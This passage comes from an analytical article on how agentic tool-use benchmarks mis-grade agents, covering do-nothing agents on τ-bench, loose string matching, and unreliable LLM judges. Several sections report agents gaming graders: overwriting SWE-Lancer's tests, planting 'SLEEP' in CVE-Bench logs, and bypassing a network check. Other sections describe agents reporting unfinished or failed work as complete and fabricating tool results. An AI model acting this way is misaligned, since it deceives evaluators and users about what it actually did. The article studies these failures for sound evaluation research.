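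Zhu and colleagues report that the empty agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the airline tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a set of slides on the checklist study, Zhu makes the same comparison with o3-mini-high, which also scored 35%. Today's leading models score far higher than either. The empty agent could beat a working one partly because it never makes a wrong change. An agent that tries to help may cancel a ticket it should have left alone, and so fail a task that the empty agent passes.

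The empty agent, which does nothing, also gets the same result every time it attempts a task. Its pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts, therefore stays at 38% for every k, while a real agent's falls as k grows. Pass^k is meant to reward reliability, but increasing k makes the empty agent look better relative to real agents.

### What the free passes do to a score

Suppose an agent passes all of these tasks by default and solves a share *p* of the others. Its airline score is then

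score = 0.38 + 0.62 × p

An agent that passes the 38% of tasks that require no action and solves a fifth of the others scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%. A reader would think it can handle half of what customers ask, but it has solved only about six of the 31 tasks that require action. In the shop, where only 6% of the tasks require no action, the same agent would score about 25%.

The free passes also shrink the differences between agents' scores. If one agent solves 20% of the other tasks and a second solves 60%, their airline scores are about 50% and 75%, a gap of 25 points instead of 40.

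The 38% isn't the lowest possible score, since an agent that wrongly changes the database can score less. An agent that gets half of the refusal tasks and half of the other tasks right also scores 50%. Unlike the agent that refuses by default, it grants half of the requests it should turn down. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of task would show this difference.

Zhu and colleagues say the fault overestimates performance by 38%. That is accurate for the empty agent, which has no ability, but a real agent may read the policy and refuse for the right reason, in which case its pass is correct. The overestimate for a real model could therefore be anything from zero to 38 points, and finding the figure for a particular model would require reading its runs.

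### A patch, and a customer whose orders were not returned

According to the study's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the do-nothing agent no longer scores as high as 38% after a patch. The announcement doesn't include the agent's new score or an explanation of how the patch changes the grading.

Rejecting empty messages would catch the silent agent but not one that talks without doing anything useful. The July 2026 audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues found such a case in Task 10 of τ²-bench, where a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers her to a human without calling the return tool. The grader passes the run because the database is unchanged and no other check requires a return, but the experts judged it a failure.

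Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the expected database contained no returns. If the shop's policy allowed them, the answer key is wrong as well. If the policy ruled them out, the agent was right not to make them, but perhaps it should have explained this to the customer instead of transferring her. The final database can't settle this, because it is the same whether the agent had a good reason for the transfer or simply gave up.

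### Telling a refusal from silence

Removing every task whose correct outcome is a refusal would solve the problem, but it would make the benchmark worse. τ-bench's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the 24-hour rule, so an agent that cancels every reservation it is asked to cancel would lose no points in a test without refusals, even though it would cost the airline money in real use.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues test programming agents in a similar way in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. Their benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 tasks in which no code needs changing. They built it because agents that maintain software will receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and should then leave the code alone.

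Tasks like these also reward a habit of not acting. In a post about the benchmark, ETH SRI, the research group behind it, describes a further experiment in which an earlier agent had already tried to fix the bug and got it wrong. The new agent had instructions to fix the problem, or to abstain if it was already resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, although the bug was still there. Those empty patches would have counted as correct on a task that needed no change.

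A benchmark can keep an agent from passing refusal tasks by doing nothing if it pairs each one with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant. In one version of the airline task, the customer asks to cancel booking JK9O19, which she made 21 hours ago, and the agent should cancel it. In the other, she made the booking three weeks ago and has no insurance, so the agent should refuse. If the grader gives credit only when the agent gets both right, an agent that does nothing fails, and so does one that always cancels.

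The other remedy is to check the record of the run. The grader can require that the agent looked up the booking date, fare and insurance status and then told the customer it was refusing the request, two conditions that the silent agent fails.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses a test of this kind and calls the correct behaviour "investigated non-action". To pass, the agent must have looked up evidence about the right item in its current state, so an agent that opens some other booking and then refuses to cancel JK9O19 gets no credit.

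A rule that requires a particular call can be too strict, because the agent may have learned the booking date from another tool. Checking whether the date appeared in any observation is safer. Even then, a lookup doesn't prove that the agent used what it found. An agent that opens every booking and refuses every request would satisfy the rule, and only the paired task would expose it. On the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend measuring the process alongside the outcome, which allows for both the lookup check and the paired task.

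### Printing the whole database

τ-bench's search for a required string has a different weakness, because it ignores everything else in the agent's messages.

Zhu and colleagues tested it with a second artificial agent, which outputs all the data in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The study's appendix shows where these figures come from:

| Tasks passed | Airline | Shop |
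|---|---|---|
| By returning nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Only by printing the database | 2% | 3.6% |
| Total | 40% | 9.6% |

In its summary of findings, the study reports that τ-bench lets agents list every possible answer, "overestimating performance by 40%". However, 38 of those 40 points come from tasks that an empty message would have passed. Listing answers by printing the database adds only one airline task and about four shop tasks.

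The addition is small because the agent must also leave the database in the correct state. An agent can print every refund amount in the system and still fail if it was supposed to cancel a booking and didn't. A benchmark that grades only the reply doesn't have this safeguard.

Agents often list more than a customer asked for. This is a milder version of reciting the database to customers, which no company would accept in a deployed agent. For example, a customer asks for the price of the cheapest flight, and the agent lists a dozen flights with their prices. The run passes because the list includes the required price, even if the agent picked the wrong flight as the cheapest or never worked out which one was.

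### The right words in a wrong answer

Some required strings are so short that an agent could produce them by accident. Zhu and colleagues give "4" as an example. Suppose a shop customer asks how many lamps are in stock, and the correct answer is four. The table shows how three matching rules would grade five possible replies.

| Reply | "4" appears anywhere | "4" appears as a separate number | The whole reply is "4" |
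|---|---|---|---|
| There are 4 lamps in stock. | Correct pass | Correct pass | False fail |
| There are four lamps in stock. | False fail | False fail | False fail |
| There are 14 lamps in stock. | False pass | Correct fail | Correct fail |
| There are 3, 4 or 5 lamps in stock. | False pass | False pass | Correct fail |
| There are not 4 lamps in stock, only 2. | False pass | False pass | Correct fail |

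The loosest rule makes both kinds of mistake, because it passes "14" and fails "four". Requiring a separate number removes one false pass and adds no false failures in this example. Requiring the whole reply to match removes the other two false passes, but it also fails the first reply, the one most shops would want their agent to give.

The checklist calls the cases in the last two rows listing and negation. Zhu and colleagues found that neither τ-bench nor WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, guards against either. They didn't measure how often agents pass with a negated answer. It may be rare, since an agent has little reason to mention the correct number only to deny it.

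Adding spellings to the answer key helps with "four" but lets more wrong replies through. If the key accepts "four" anywhere in the message, "fourteen" passes too. No matching rule helps if the string in the key is wrong, as with the $1,628 in Task 7.

Benchmark designers can avoid part of the trade-off by telling the agent to answer with only a number. Zhu and colleagues note that ignoring the stated format is then a real failure. This suits questions with short factual answers, but it is an odd requirement for an agent that is supposed to be talking to a customer.

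### WebArena errs in both directions

WebArena uses whole-string matching for some tasks, substring matching for others, and also an LLM judge. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults raise agents' success rates by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

One cause is that the substring rule ignores irrelevant content, so an agent can pass by copying out much of a web page. Another is that some tasks have no possible answer, and the judge accepts an empty reply as a match for their reference answer, "N/A". An agent that does nothing therefore passes 4.4% of the benchmark. This is a smaller version of τ-bench's refusal problem.

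The judge also accepted a wrong answer in one task, where the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. The study doesn't separate the overestimate caused by the judge from that caused by string matching.

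Automatic checks can also fail runs that did the task, which lowers the success rate. Dong and colleagues examined runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 21.7% of those from WebArena had been wrongly rejected. In one, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, out of the ten most popular on a books forum, but the answer matching failed it.

If that share held for an agent with a recorded success rate of 60%, false fails would lower its score by almost nine points (21.7% of the 40% it failed). That is more than the highest estimate of how much false passes raise the score. The two studies used different agents, and Dong and colleagues' sample was small, so WebArena's net error could be in either direction. Correcting only the false passes might therefore make the score less accurate.

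### When the agent can plant the evidence

A string check is even weaker if it searches a log that the agent can write to. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites through known security flaws. In one of the attacks, time-based SQL injection, the attacker inserts a command into a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then times the reply to see whether it paused.

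The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

In another of the benchmark's attacks, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had been contacted, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly over the same network. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed this test so consistently in trial runs. After they blocked the shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

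An agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing a single job. The benchmark stores its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list and overwrite the files inside without the password, so an agent can replace them with a test that always passes. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a related fault in MedAgentBench, whose grader treats the harness's own success message as proof that a medical order was placed.

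These figures show what an agent could gain by exploiting the flaws. They don't show that the agents on any leaderboard did so.

### Strict checks of the final state

Graders that inspect stored data can also be too loose or too strict. WebArena and OSWorld (a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software) check only the parts of the environment that the task is about. Zhu and colleagues note that an OSWorld agent could therefore do damage elsewhere and still pass. BFCL's comparison is stricter and can fail a good run because of a difference of one full stop.

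Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that gives each task a list of conditions the final data must meet, such as the existence of a calendar event. A run that misses any condition fails. An LLM judge may assess qualities like the tone of a reply, but it can't reverse that failure.

They ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the 420 automatic verdicts with those of human experts. The experts disagreed with 19 verdicts, and in every case they passed a run that the check had failed. At least 17 of these errors came from the coded conditions, because the judge rejected only two runs that had met all of those conditions.

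The grader made no false passes, which is encouraging, but it had few chances to make one because the experts judged only 55 of the 420 runs to be real failures. A grader that wrongly passes one failed run in 20 would still have about a 6% chance of making no false passes in 55 failed runs.

The 19 false fails also weren't spread evenly across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none and GPT-4o mini had six. The experts judged that Sonnet 4.6 completed 66 of the 70 tasks and GPT-4o mini completed 64, but their Tool-Veritas scores were 66 and 58, so a gap of two tasks became a gap of eight. MiniMax-M3 also completed 66 tasks according to the experts, but its Tool-Veritas score was 62.

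## How reliable are language models as graders of tool use?

Coded checks like those in Tool-Veritas need an outcome that the designers can specify in advance, and many tasks don't have one. If a user asks for a summary of today's news, saved as a PDF, the right content changes every day and an agent can find it with any of several search tools. A fixed answer would soon be out of date, and a fixed rule would have to list every combination of tools that could complete the task. For these reasons, *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge on its 95 everyday tasks, which agents solve with a collection of 527 tools.

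A judge can also accept "four lamps" where a string search for "4" would reject the reply. But the judge can misjudge a run, and can give different verdicts on the same run.

### How 17 solved answers became a 50.5% pass rate

ToolBench, the 2023 benchmark built on online services, used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its judge. For each task, the judge decided whether the task was solvable and whether the agent's answer solved it, and it could answer "unsure" to either question. A rule then turned the two verdicts into a result:

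| Verdict on the task | Verdict on the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Solved | Pass |
| Solvable | Unsolved | Fail |
| Solvable | Unsure | Random |
| Unsure | Solved | Pass |
| Unsure | Unsolved or unsure | Random |
| Unsolvable | Anything | Pass |

The last line is presumably meant to avoid penalizing agents for impossible tasks, but it gives them credit for those tasks instead of leaving them out of the score.

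Guo and colleagues ran an agent on the same 200 tasks six times for their StableToolBench paper. In three runs the agent worked straight through each task, and in the other three it used the search method that can backtrack.

| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through, first | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Straight through, second | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
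| Straight through, third | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| With search, first | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| With search, second | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| With search, third | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

In the first run with search, the agent passed 101 of the 200 tasks, although the judge counted only 17 answers as solved. The rule gave it 68 passes for tasks that the judge called unsolvable. Even if all 17 solved answers belonged to other tasks, that makes 85, so at least 16 more passes must have come from random draws. (The table seems to leave something out, because the first two pass rates are slightly higher than the rule could produce from the published counts.)

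The judge labelled between 23 and 68 tasks unsolvable in each of the six runs, although the tasks were identical. This also distorted the comparison between the two methods. Search raised the average pass rate from 34% to about 51%, but nearly all of that gain came from how the judge classified the tasks, since the average share of answers judged solved rose only from 9.2% to 9.8%.

Guo and colleagues fixed the set of tasks in advance, keeping the 765 of 1,100 that a panel of three models judged solvable, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They then compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo with human labels on 50 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 68% and GPT-4 Turbo on 74%, a difference of three answers. Dropping the rule probably improved the benchmark more than the better judge did. Both judges are long outdated.

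### What the judge gets to read

Judges differ in how much of a run they receive. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge little more than the agent's final answer. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks has a list of claims that a correct answer must contain, such as the start date of an advertising campaign. The judge checks the answer against each claim separately and gives 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The run passes if the average is at least 0.75.

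This design limits what the judge has to check. An agent that invents the campaign's date will usually fail, because the claim contains the real one. But an agent that guesses the date correctly, or remembers it from training, gets the same credit as one that looked it up. Bandi and colleagues try to limit this problem by writing tasks that an agent can't answer without tools. The judge also can't detect whether the agent deleted a file along the way.

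The judge's instructions also allow numbers to differ by up to 5%, unless the claim depends on precision. In the airline example, a judge applying that tolerance could accept a promised refund of $265 instead of $255.

Judging an agent only by its reply is riskier when the task is to take an action than when it is to find information. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested agents in setups that could alter their commands before running them. In one group of 949 failed runs, the agents reported 665 (70%) as completed, and a judge that saw only those reports would have had little reason to doubt them.

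LiveMCPBench's judge receives much more: the task, a list of key points the agent must satisfy, the final reply, the history of tool calls and the tools' descriptions. It is instructed to fail an agent that answers from memory. But it doesn't inspect the files or data the agent was supposed to change, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge. A tool like MedAgentBench's, which confirms orders it never stores, could therefore mislead both the agent and the judge.

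A judge that sees only part of the history can fail correct answers. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with three successive requests, the judge checks each answer against only the tool output for the current request. If the agent reuses a fact it found earlier or corrects a wrong observation, the judge may treat the answer as unsupported. The paper does not establish how much this affects the ranking of models.

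A judge's instructions can affect its grades as much as the evidence it sees. *CIPO* (2026), a study of a training method, gives its judge the full calls and tool output, plus a reference trajectory as one possible solution. But it tells the judge to overlook errors from the simulated tools if the agent's call was reasonable, and its main success rate counts partly completed tasks as successes. These choices may be sensible for comparing strategies, but the resulting rate does not measure the share of users who got what they asked for.

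### Experts disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts

In the July 2026 audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of 95 LiveMCPBench runs (30.5%) and 12 of 89 MCP-Atlas runs (13.5%).

These rates fall on either side of the 20% for BFCL's coded checks, so an LLM judge isn't necessarily less accurate than a program. MCP-Atlas may do better than LiveMCPBench because its judge compares an answer with known facts, while LiveMCPBench's judge must decide from a long record whether the whole task was done. As with BFCL, the paper doesn't divide these errors into false passes and false fails.

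The audit's LiveMCPBench scores came from OpenBench, an evaluation package whose default grader differs from the one the benchmark was designed to use. Mo and colleagues supply a verified list of key points for every task and recommend DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. OpenBench has a model write new key points each time and uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Some of the 29 disagreements may therefore result from OpenBench's changes to the grader.

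### Two random steps and 23 reruns

OpenBench's grader calls a language model twice for each task. The first call writes criteria based on the task, and the second judges whether the run meets them. Either call can give a different result when repeated. The grader uses the human-written steps only if the first call fails.

Mo and colleagues publish two sets of key points for one task, which show how much the criteria can vary. The agent has to produce a PDF about reading trends on the Chinese app WeChat, with a word cloud, and save it under a given name in a given folder. The list written by DeepSeek-V3 repeats these requirements. The human list leaves out the file name and folder, but includes creating a Word document and converting it to PDF. A strict judge using the human list could therefore fail an agent that wrote the PDF directly, although it would have no reason to do so using DeepSeek-V3's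 list.

Generated criteria aren't necessarily worse. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, most judges agreed with human annotators more often when they used generated key points. OpenBench's approach is a problem because the criteria can change between two attempts at the same task.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same settings. The success rate ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

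A standard deviation of 5.4 points is large. If each task were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of a pass, it would be about 4.7 points, and it would be lower if the agent reliably passed some tasks and failed others, as agents usually do. With 23 runs, the difference between 4.7 and 5.4 could be chance. Even so, either most tasks were close to unpredictable, or something changed the results of many tasks at once. LiveMCPBench's tools fetch live data, so an outage at one search service could have done that.

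A standard deviation of 5.4 means that two runs of the same agent can differ by up to 15 points. In the original paper, nine of the 12 models scored within 14 points of each other. That paper used fixed key points and a different judge, so its scores may be steadier, but it reports only one run per model.

The 18.9-point spread can't be attributed to the judge's inconsistency alone, because the agent also started afresh each time and may have chosen different tools or found different pages. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a test that would separate the sources of variation, although they didn't run it. The test would involve saving one complete set of runs and grading it repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new criteria each time.

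| What the tester repeats | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| Judging saved runs with fixed criteria | The verdicts |
| Writing new criteria and judging the saved runs | The criteria and the verdicts |
| The whole benchmark | The criteria, the verdicts, the agent's actions and the live tools |

If the sources are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. If the second test gave a standard deviation of 3 points, grading would account for 9 of about 29 units of variance, or roughly 31%, and the agent and its tools would account for the rest. Developers would need this breakdown to decide what to fix, since a more consistent judge would do little to reduce variation that comes from the agent.

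### LiveMCPBench's own check of its judge

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is too harsh on LiveMCPBench when it complains that benchmark designers have adopted LLM judges for tool calls without a basic check of their reliability. Mo and colleagues had people grade the runs of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and found that DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human grades 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge in OpenBench, agreed about 75% of the time. The audit's figure of 69.5% is moderately lower.

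The published statistics are detailed enough to work out which way the judge erred:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge passed | 75 of 95 (78.9%) | 67 of 95 (70.5%) |
| Runs the human annotators passed | 67 of 95 (70.5%) | 63 of 95 (66.3%) |
| False passes | 13 | 13 |
| False fails | 5 | 9 |

The judge's success rates were higher than the annotators' by about eight points for Sonnet 4 and about four for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 still came first under the annotators' grading, but its lead shrank from eight tasks to four.

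An agreement rate of 79% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the annotators passed 67 of Sonnet 4's 95 runs. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with them 70.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 81.1% on the same runs, while the weakest judge, DeepSeek-R1, reached 58.9%, worse than passing everything. A majority vote among the candidate judges reached 77.9%, slightly below the best single judge.

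In 45% of the disagreements, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished, or acted as if it had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this. In one run, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it. The judge had the history of tool calls, but passed the run because the file had been created. Mo and colleagues suspect that the judge misses details in very long records.

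They argue that invented tool calls and tool output do little harm, because the judge caught 8 of the 11 errors these caused. That seems right, but the 45% shows that agents more often mislead the judge by treating unfinished work as finished. The audit also lists this fault among its causes of wrong verdicts.

### Checking a judge against people with the same evidence

In the first version of the MCP-Atlas paper, Bandi and colleagues also tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, against three people who rated the claims for 100 tasks. The judge agreed with the majority of the raters 78% of the time. The audit's lower error rate of 13.5% is consistent with this, because the audit compared verdicts on whole runs, and a wrong rating on one claim often leaves a run on the same side of the 0.75 threshold. For example, if an answer satisfies all four of a task's claims and the judge wrongly gives one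 of them no points, the average is 0.75 and the run still passes.

The human raters used the same rubric as the judge, which limits what the comparison can reveal. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) makes this choice explicitly. Its three experts graded 100 runs with the same information as the judge, so that any disagreement would come from judgement and not from unequal evidence. This is a good test of whether the judge reads its evidence as a person would, but it can't show whether that evidence is sufficient. If an agent claims to have sent an email and the record of its calls is missing, the person and the judge may both believe it and therefore agree. The audit can catch this because its experts read everything.

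Researchers can test graders without any human labels by using runs whose correct verdict is already known. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a fixed agent and labels that are correct by construction, so a judge that marks a clean run as faulty is certainly wrong. But constructed mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those real agents make.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge against BFCL's checking program on GPT-4o's attempts at the benchmark's multi-turn tasks. The judge graded each attempt from the calls, the tools' replies and a summary of the current state. It passed 96.7% of the runs that the program had passed and failed 87.5% of those the program had failed. When simulated tools supplied the replies, agreement on passed runs fell to 91.3%, while agreement on failed runs stayed the same.

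Error rates like these would raise weak agents' scores the most. If the checker were always right, an agent that solved 20% of the tasks would get a score of about 29% from the judge with real tools, because the judge would pass 12.5% of its failures. An agent that solved 80% would still score about 80%, so the gap between the two would shrink from 60 points to 51. But BFCL's checker seems too strict, so the judge may sometimes have been right to pass a run that the checker had failed.

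### Changing the judge but not the runs

On both benchmarks, the same runs have been graded by more than one judge, so variation between an agent's runs does not affect the comparison. When Mo and colleagues regraded all 12 models' runs with Qwen2.5-72B, every score fell, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 lost one point and GPT-4.1 mini lost almost 13, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 20. Mo and colleagues emphasise that the ranking hardly changed. The top three kept their places, but DeepSeek-R1 dropped from a tie for fourth to seventh.

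Bandi and colleagues had three newer judges grade 20 models on all 1,000 tasks. Each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the highest average success rate, 65.4%, and GPT-5.4 the lowest, 62.3%. Muse Spark ranked first under all three judges, but Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second under Gemini 3.1 Pro, third under GPT-5.4 and fifth under Claude Opus 4.6.

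The Claude judge ranked Opus 4.7 lowest, which is some evidence against the worry that judges favour models from their own company. Bandi and colleagues sensibly treat small differences near the top of the ranking as within the uncertainty of the grading. The range is narrower than in LiveMCPBench, which suggests that separate factual claims leave a judge less room for interpretation, but the judges were also stronger and the larger number of tasks averages out more of their random errors. All three judges read only the final answer, so their agreement can't rule out mistakes caused by not seeing the rest of the record.

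Scores published at different times may come from different judges. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge for its *MCP Atlas* leaderboard and rescored every model. In the December 2025 version, GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro by 60.6% to 54.1%. After the update, Gemini 3 Pro led by 70.3% to 67.6%. The new judge may not be the reason for the reversal, because Scale AI also began retrying tools after temporary errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls.

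Bandi and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a score name the judge and keep its version fixed. But the leaderboard's description of the grading still names Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the paper attributes the same updated scores to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

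## How far does the success rate move when the same runs are graded differently?

LiveMCPBench's 18.9-point spread reflected changes in both the agent's behaviour and the grading. In *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, Gurram (2026) graded the same runs separately with a rule that looks for shared words, a panel of three LLM judges, and a program that checks the tool calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate was 63.4% with the shared-word rule and 5.6% with the program.

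### Three ways to grade a question about the weather

The tasks involve calendars, weather and medical records. Their tools are Python functions that always give the same reply to the same call and return an error message if an argument is invalid. One request is for the weather in Dubai on 12 October 2024. The answer exists only in the simulation, so an agent can't know it without calling the weather tool.

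Each task has a reference text, but the text describes the task instead of answering it. For a question about the weather in Dubai, it might say that the agent should report the weather for that city and date, but it wouldn't give the temperature. Comparing a reply with this text shows whether the reply is on topic, but not whether it is true.

The substring rule passes a reply if the first 20 characters of the reference text appear in the reply's first 200 characters, or if the reply shares even one word of more than three letters with the reference text. "It is 31 degrees in Dubai" would therefore pass whatever the simulated temperature was.

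The judge panel consists of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge classifies the reply as matching or not matching the reference text in substance, and the majority label is final.

The third grader, a structured validator, doesn't use the reference text. Because the tools are predictable, it can derive the right calls from the request and compare the run with what those calls return. It makes four checks:

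1. The agent ran the right tools.
2. The calls had the right parameters, such as the city and the date.
3. The stored data ended in the right state, for example with a new meeting in the calendar.
4. The values in the reply match those that the right calls return.

An agent that guesses Dubai's temperature correctly without calling the tool fails the first check, and so fails the task.

### Seven models, three rankings

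Gurram applied all three graders to the same 1,871 stored runs by seven models.

| Model | Runs | Substring rule | Judge panel | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 306 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 306 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 306 | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 306 | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 306 | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
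| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 306 | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Across all runs, the success rate is about 65% with the substring rule, 31% with the panel and 47% with the validator. The substring rule also hides most of the differences between models. The seven models' success rates are within 22 points of each other under that rule, but span more than 70 points under the validator.

The rankings from the substring rule and the validator are almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Of the 21 pairs that the seven models form, the two graders rank 12 in the same order and nine in opposite orders, so τ is (12 − 9)/21, or 0.14.

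That figure depends heavily on o3-mini, which has only 35 runs but accounts for five of the nine reversed pairs. Without it, 11 of the remaining 15 pairs agree, which gives a τ of 0.47. The judge panel has a similar τ (0.52) with all seven models included. The evidence for a badly distorted ranking therefore comes mainly from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose 58-point drop is far too large to be chance.

The substring rule is also much looser than the string check in τ-bench, which looks for a specific value, such as a refund amount. τ-bench also compares the database. The 58 points are therefore an example of what can go wrong when any shared word is enough to pass, not an estimate of the error in τ-bench's scores.

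### Answers written before any tool ran

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of these runs. It usually wrote a tool call, but the harness never executed it.

The harness was designed for models to write each tool call as text, wait for the tool's reply, and write a final answer once they had what they needed. But it didn't make them stop after the call, so a model could write the call and the final answer in one output. The harness then accepted the answer and ended the run without running the tool, so the model reported a result it had only predicted.

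The validator classed 51.0% of Gemini's runs as fabricated, meaning the reply presented a result as tool output when no tool had supplied it. The substring rule passed such replies because they mentioned the right city or meeting.

The validator's 5.6% isn't a good measure of Gemini's ability to use tools either. The model ran a tool in only about 6% of its runs, so it must have passed nearly all of those runs. The low score fairly reflects how the model performed in this harness, but it might have scored very differently in a harness that made it wait for the tool.

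Other results from the study also suggest that the harness affected how the models performed. In a separate set of runs by proprietary models, 469 runs had no executed tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written a call and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, made tool calls in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for calls. GPT-4o mini's success rate under the validator rose from 28.2% to 54.5% in a rerun that showed it which parameters each tool takes.

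In that separate set, GPT-4o never fabricated a result, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of runs and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. Both figures are lower bounds because the rule used to count fabrications missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

Models also make up results after a tool has run and failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and gave it an unusable reply. In 14.1% of cases, the model either stated a value that the reply didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, and zero when the tool reported an error. Instructing the model to first state whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

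Stand-in tool replies that pair empty or damaged data with a success message can encourage agents to make up an answer. Many graders then fail both the agent that makes up a value and the agent that reports the problem, since neither gives the right value. A grader that only checks whether the reply is on topic is worse, because it may pass the made-up answer and fail the honest report.

The models in these two studies are old, but the behaviour hasn't disappeared. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes fabricated research results.

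### Judges, annotators and the same vague reference

Three annotators graded 100 of the runs in Gurram's study. The substring rule agreed with them no better than chance (Cohen's kappa of −0.011), while the LLM judges scored between 0.27 and 0.54. GPT-4o mini alone agreed with the annotators more than the three-judge panel did.

The wording of the judges' instructions strongly affected kappa. Across 17 configurations of four OpenAI judges and several prompts, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and changing the prompt for a single judge could move it by 0.23 to 0.39. The highest value, 0.72, is probably inflated, because Gurram wrote that prompt after inspecting the same 100 runs.

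The annotators, like the raters who checked MCP-Atlas's judge, worked from the same reference as the judges. Even perfect agreement between annotators and judges therefore wouldn't show that a judge could detect a made-up temperature.

### Answer keys that contradicted the request

Each task file also stores a specification of the correct solution. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator can check (38%), this specification contradicts the request. A hypothetical example is a request about Dubai whose specification expects a call for another city. An early version of the paper described the tasks and reference answers as manually verified.

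The validator avoids these errors by working from the request itself. When it used the stored specifications instead, the success rate over all seven models fell from 46.8% to 27.5%. The runs and the four checks were the same, so faulty specifications caused the entire 19-point drop. A grader that inspects every tool call is no more reliable than a crude one if it checks the calls against a faulty specification.

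### One wrong argument, measured three ways

People also use benchmarks to measure the effect of a change, such as a new prompt or a fault in a tool. Gurram tested whether the three graders would detect a deliberate mistake by replacing one argument in the agent's first tool call, before it ran, with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the replacement, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs.

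| Grader | Failed runs, original argument | Failed runs, wrong argument | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Judge panel | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Substring rule | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

When the validator grades the runs, the wrong argument clearly lowers the success rate by a large amount. When the panel grades them, the effect is small enough to be chance, and under the substring rule the success rate is slightly higher with the wrong argument than without it.

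The substring rule misses the mistake because a reply about Manchester's weather can still share a word with a reference text about London's, but that doesn't explain why the failure rate fell. The panel had already failed two-thirds of the original runs, so only the remaining third could change from a pass to a failure. It even got the direction of the change wrong for DeepSeek-V3, whose failure rate fell by 6.3 points with the panel but rose by 32.6 points with the validator.

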